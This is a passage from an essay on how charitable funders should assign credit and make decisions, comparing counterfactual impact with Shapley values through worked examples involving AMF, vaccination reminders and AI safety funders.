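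It is harder to know which of the other funders' decisions to treat as fixed. If our fund always pays for whatever SFF leaves out, SFF may respond by leaving out more. Some of Sempere's readers therefore argued that even an announced grant is not completely fixed, because the same funders will be making grants alongside each other again next year. Sempere worried that a donor could exploit someone who treats commitments as fixed, by committing early to a favourite project and leaving the other person to fund the rest.

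That is a good reason to include next year's effects in the estimate, but not to fund something that achieves nothing this year just to get a share of the credit.

### Reporting past results

For past grants, the right measure depends on what the reader will do with it. A donor who wants to know what a fund's money changed needs the fund's counterfactual impact. Someone adding up the results of several funders needs shares that don't overlap, such as Shapley values.

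Shapley values reduce the effect of both leverage and funging on a funder's credit. Sempere imagines that the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) spends $1 million on bednets and attracts another $400,000 from the Gates Foundation, which would otherwise have spent it half as well. AMF's counterfactual impact is worth $1.2 million of nets, but its Shapley value is $1.1 million, because Gates gets credit for half of the $200,000 gain. If AMF's $1 million had instead displaced $500,000 from the British aid department, which then spent it half as well, AMF's counterfactual impact would be $750,000 and its Shapley value $875,000, because the two would also split the loss.

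The weakness of these shares is that they depend on who counts as a separate contributor, even when the work is the same. In an example Sempere invented, a charity spends $100,000 reminding parents in an Indian state about vaccination, which leads to 500,000 more vaccinations. If the government counts as one contributor, the charity gets credit for 250,000 of them, at 40 cents each. If the government counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity gets credit for about 45,000, at $2.20 each.

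AI safety funders could run into this immediately. If a project needs grants from both SFF and Coefficient Giving, each gets half the credit. If Good Ventures also counts as a necessary contributor, SFF's share falls to a third.

Shapley values also require more guesswork, since someone has to estimate what every combination of contributors would have achieved. Ten contributors can form 1,023 combinations. For most grants, a funder would do better to list the other contributors and the amounts they gave, and to report its own counterfactual impact with the assumptions behind it. Readers can then avoid adding up overlapping claims of impact.

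### Agreeing on a rule in advance

Funders that can agree on a rule before they decide should choose the one that does the most good when all of them follow it. In the example with the researcher, they would pay her once and fund one of the other projects, for a total of 140. They can work this out without either measure, as long as they share what they know and agree on the values.

The Shapley value can then help divide credit or costs. It gives nobody extra credit for waiting to pay last. Sempere describes a version of Alice who treats Bob as a "sucker", waits for him to pay, and then claims all 15 units of P for herself. Under the Shapley value, she gets 7.5 no matter when she pays. But if funders compete for these shares, they gain by joining projects that already have enough money, so the rule needs a limit on what each project can receive. The half-and-half split that Good Ventures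 once used is easier to apply because it doesn't require estimating what every combination of funders would achieve.

Much of the published disagreement comes from treating these questions as one. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* calls the Shapley value "indisputably correct" for situations with cooperation, while the 2026 essay treats the matter as settled in favour of counterfactual impact. The essay was a reply to the philosopher Leif Wenar, who had asked whether a donor deserves all the credit for saving a boy's life when the boy's mother chose to use the donated net. A reader commented that Wenar was asking how to assign credit, while the essay was defending a rule for making decisions. The reader was right, because the donor can give the mother her share of the credit and still have good reason to pay for the net.
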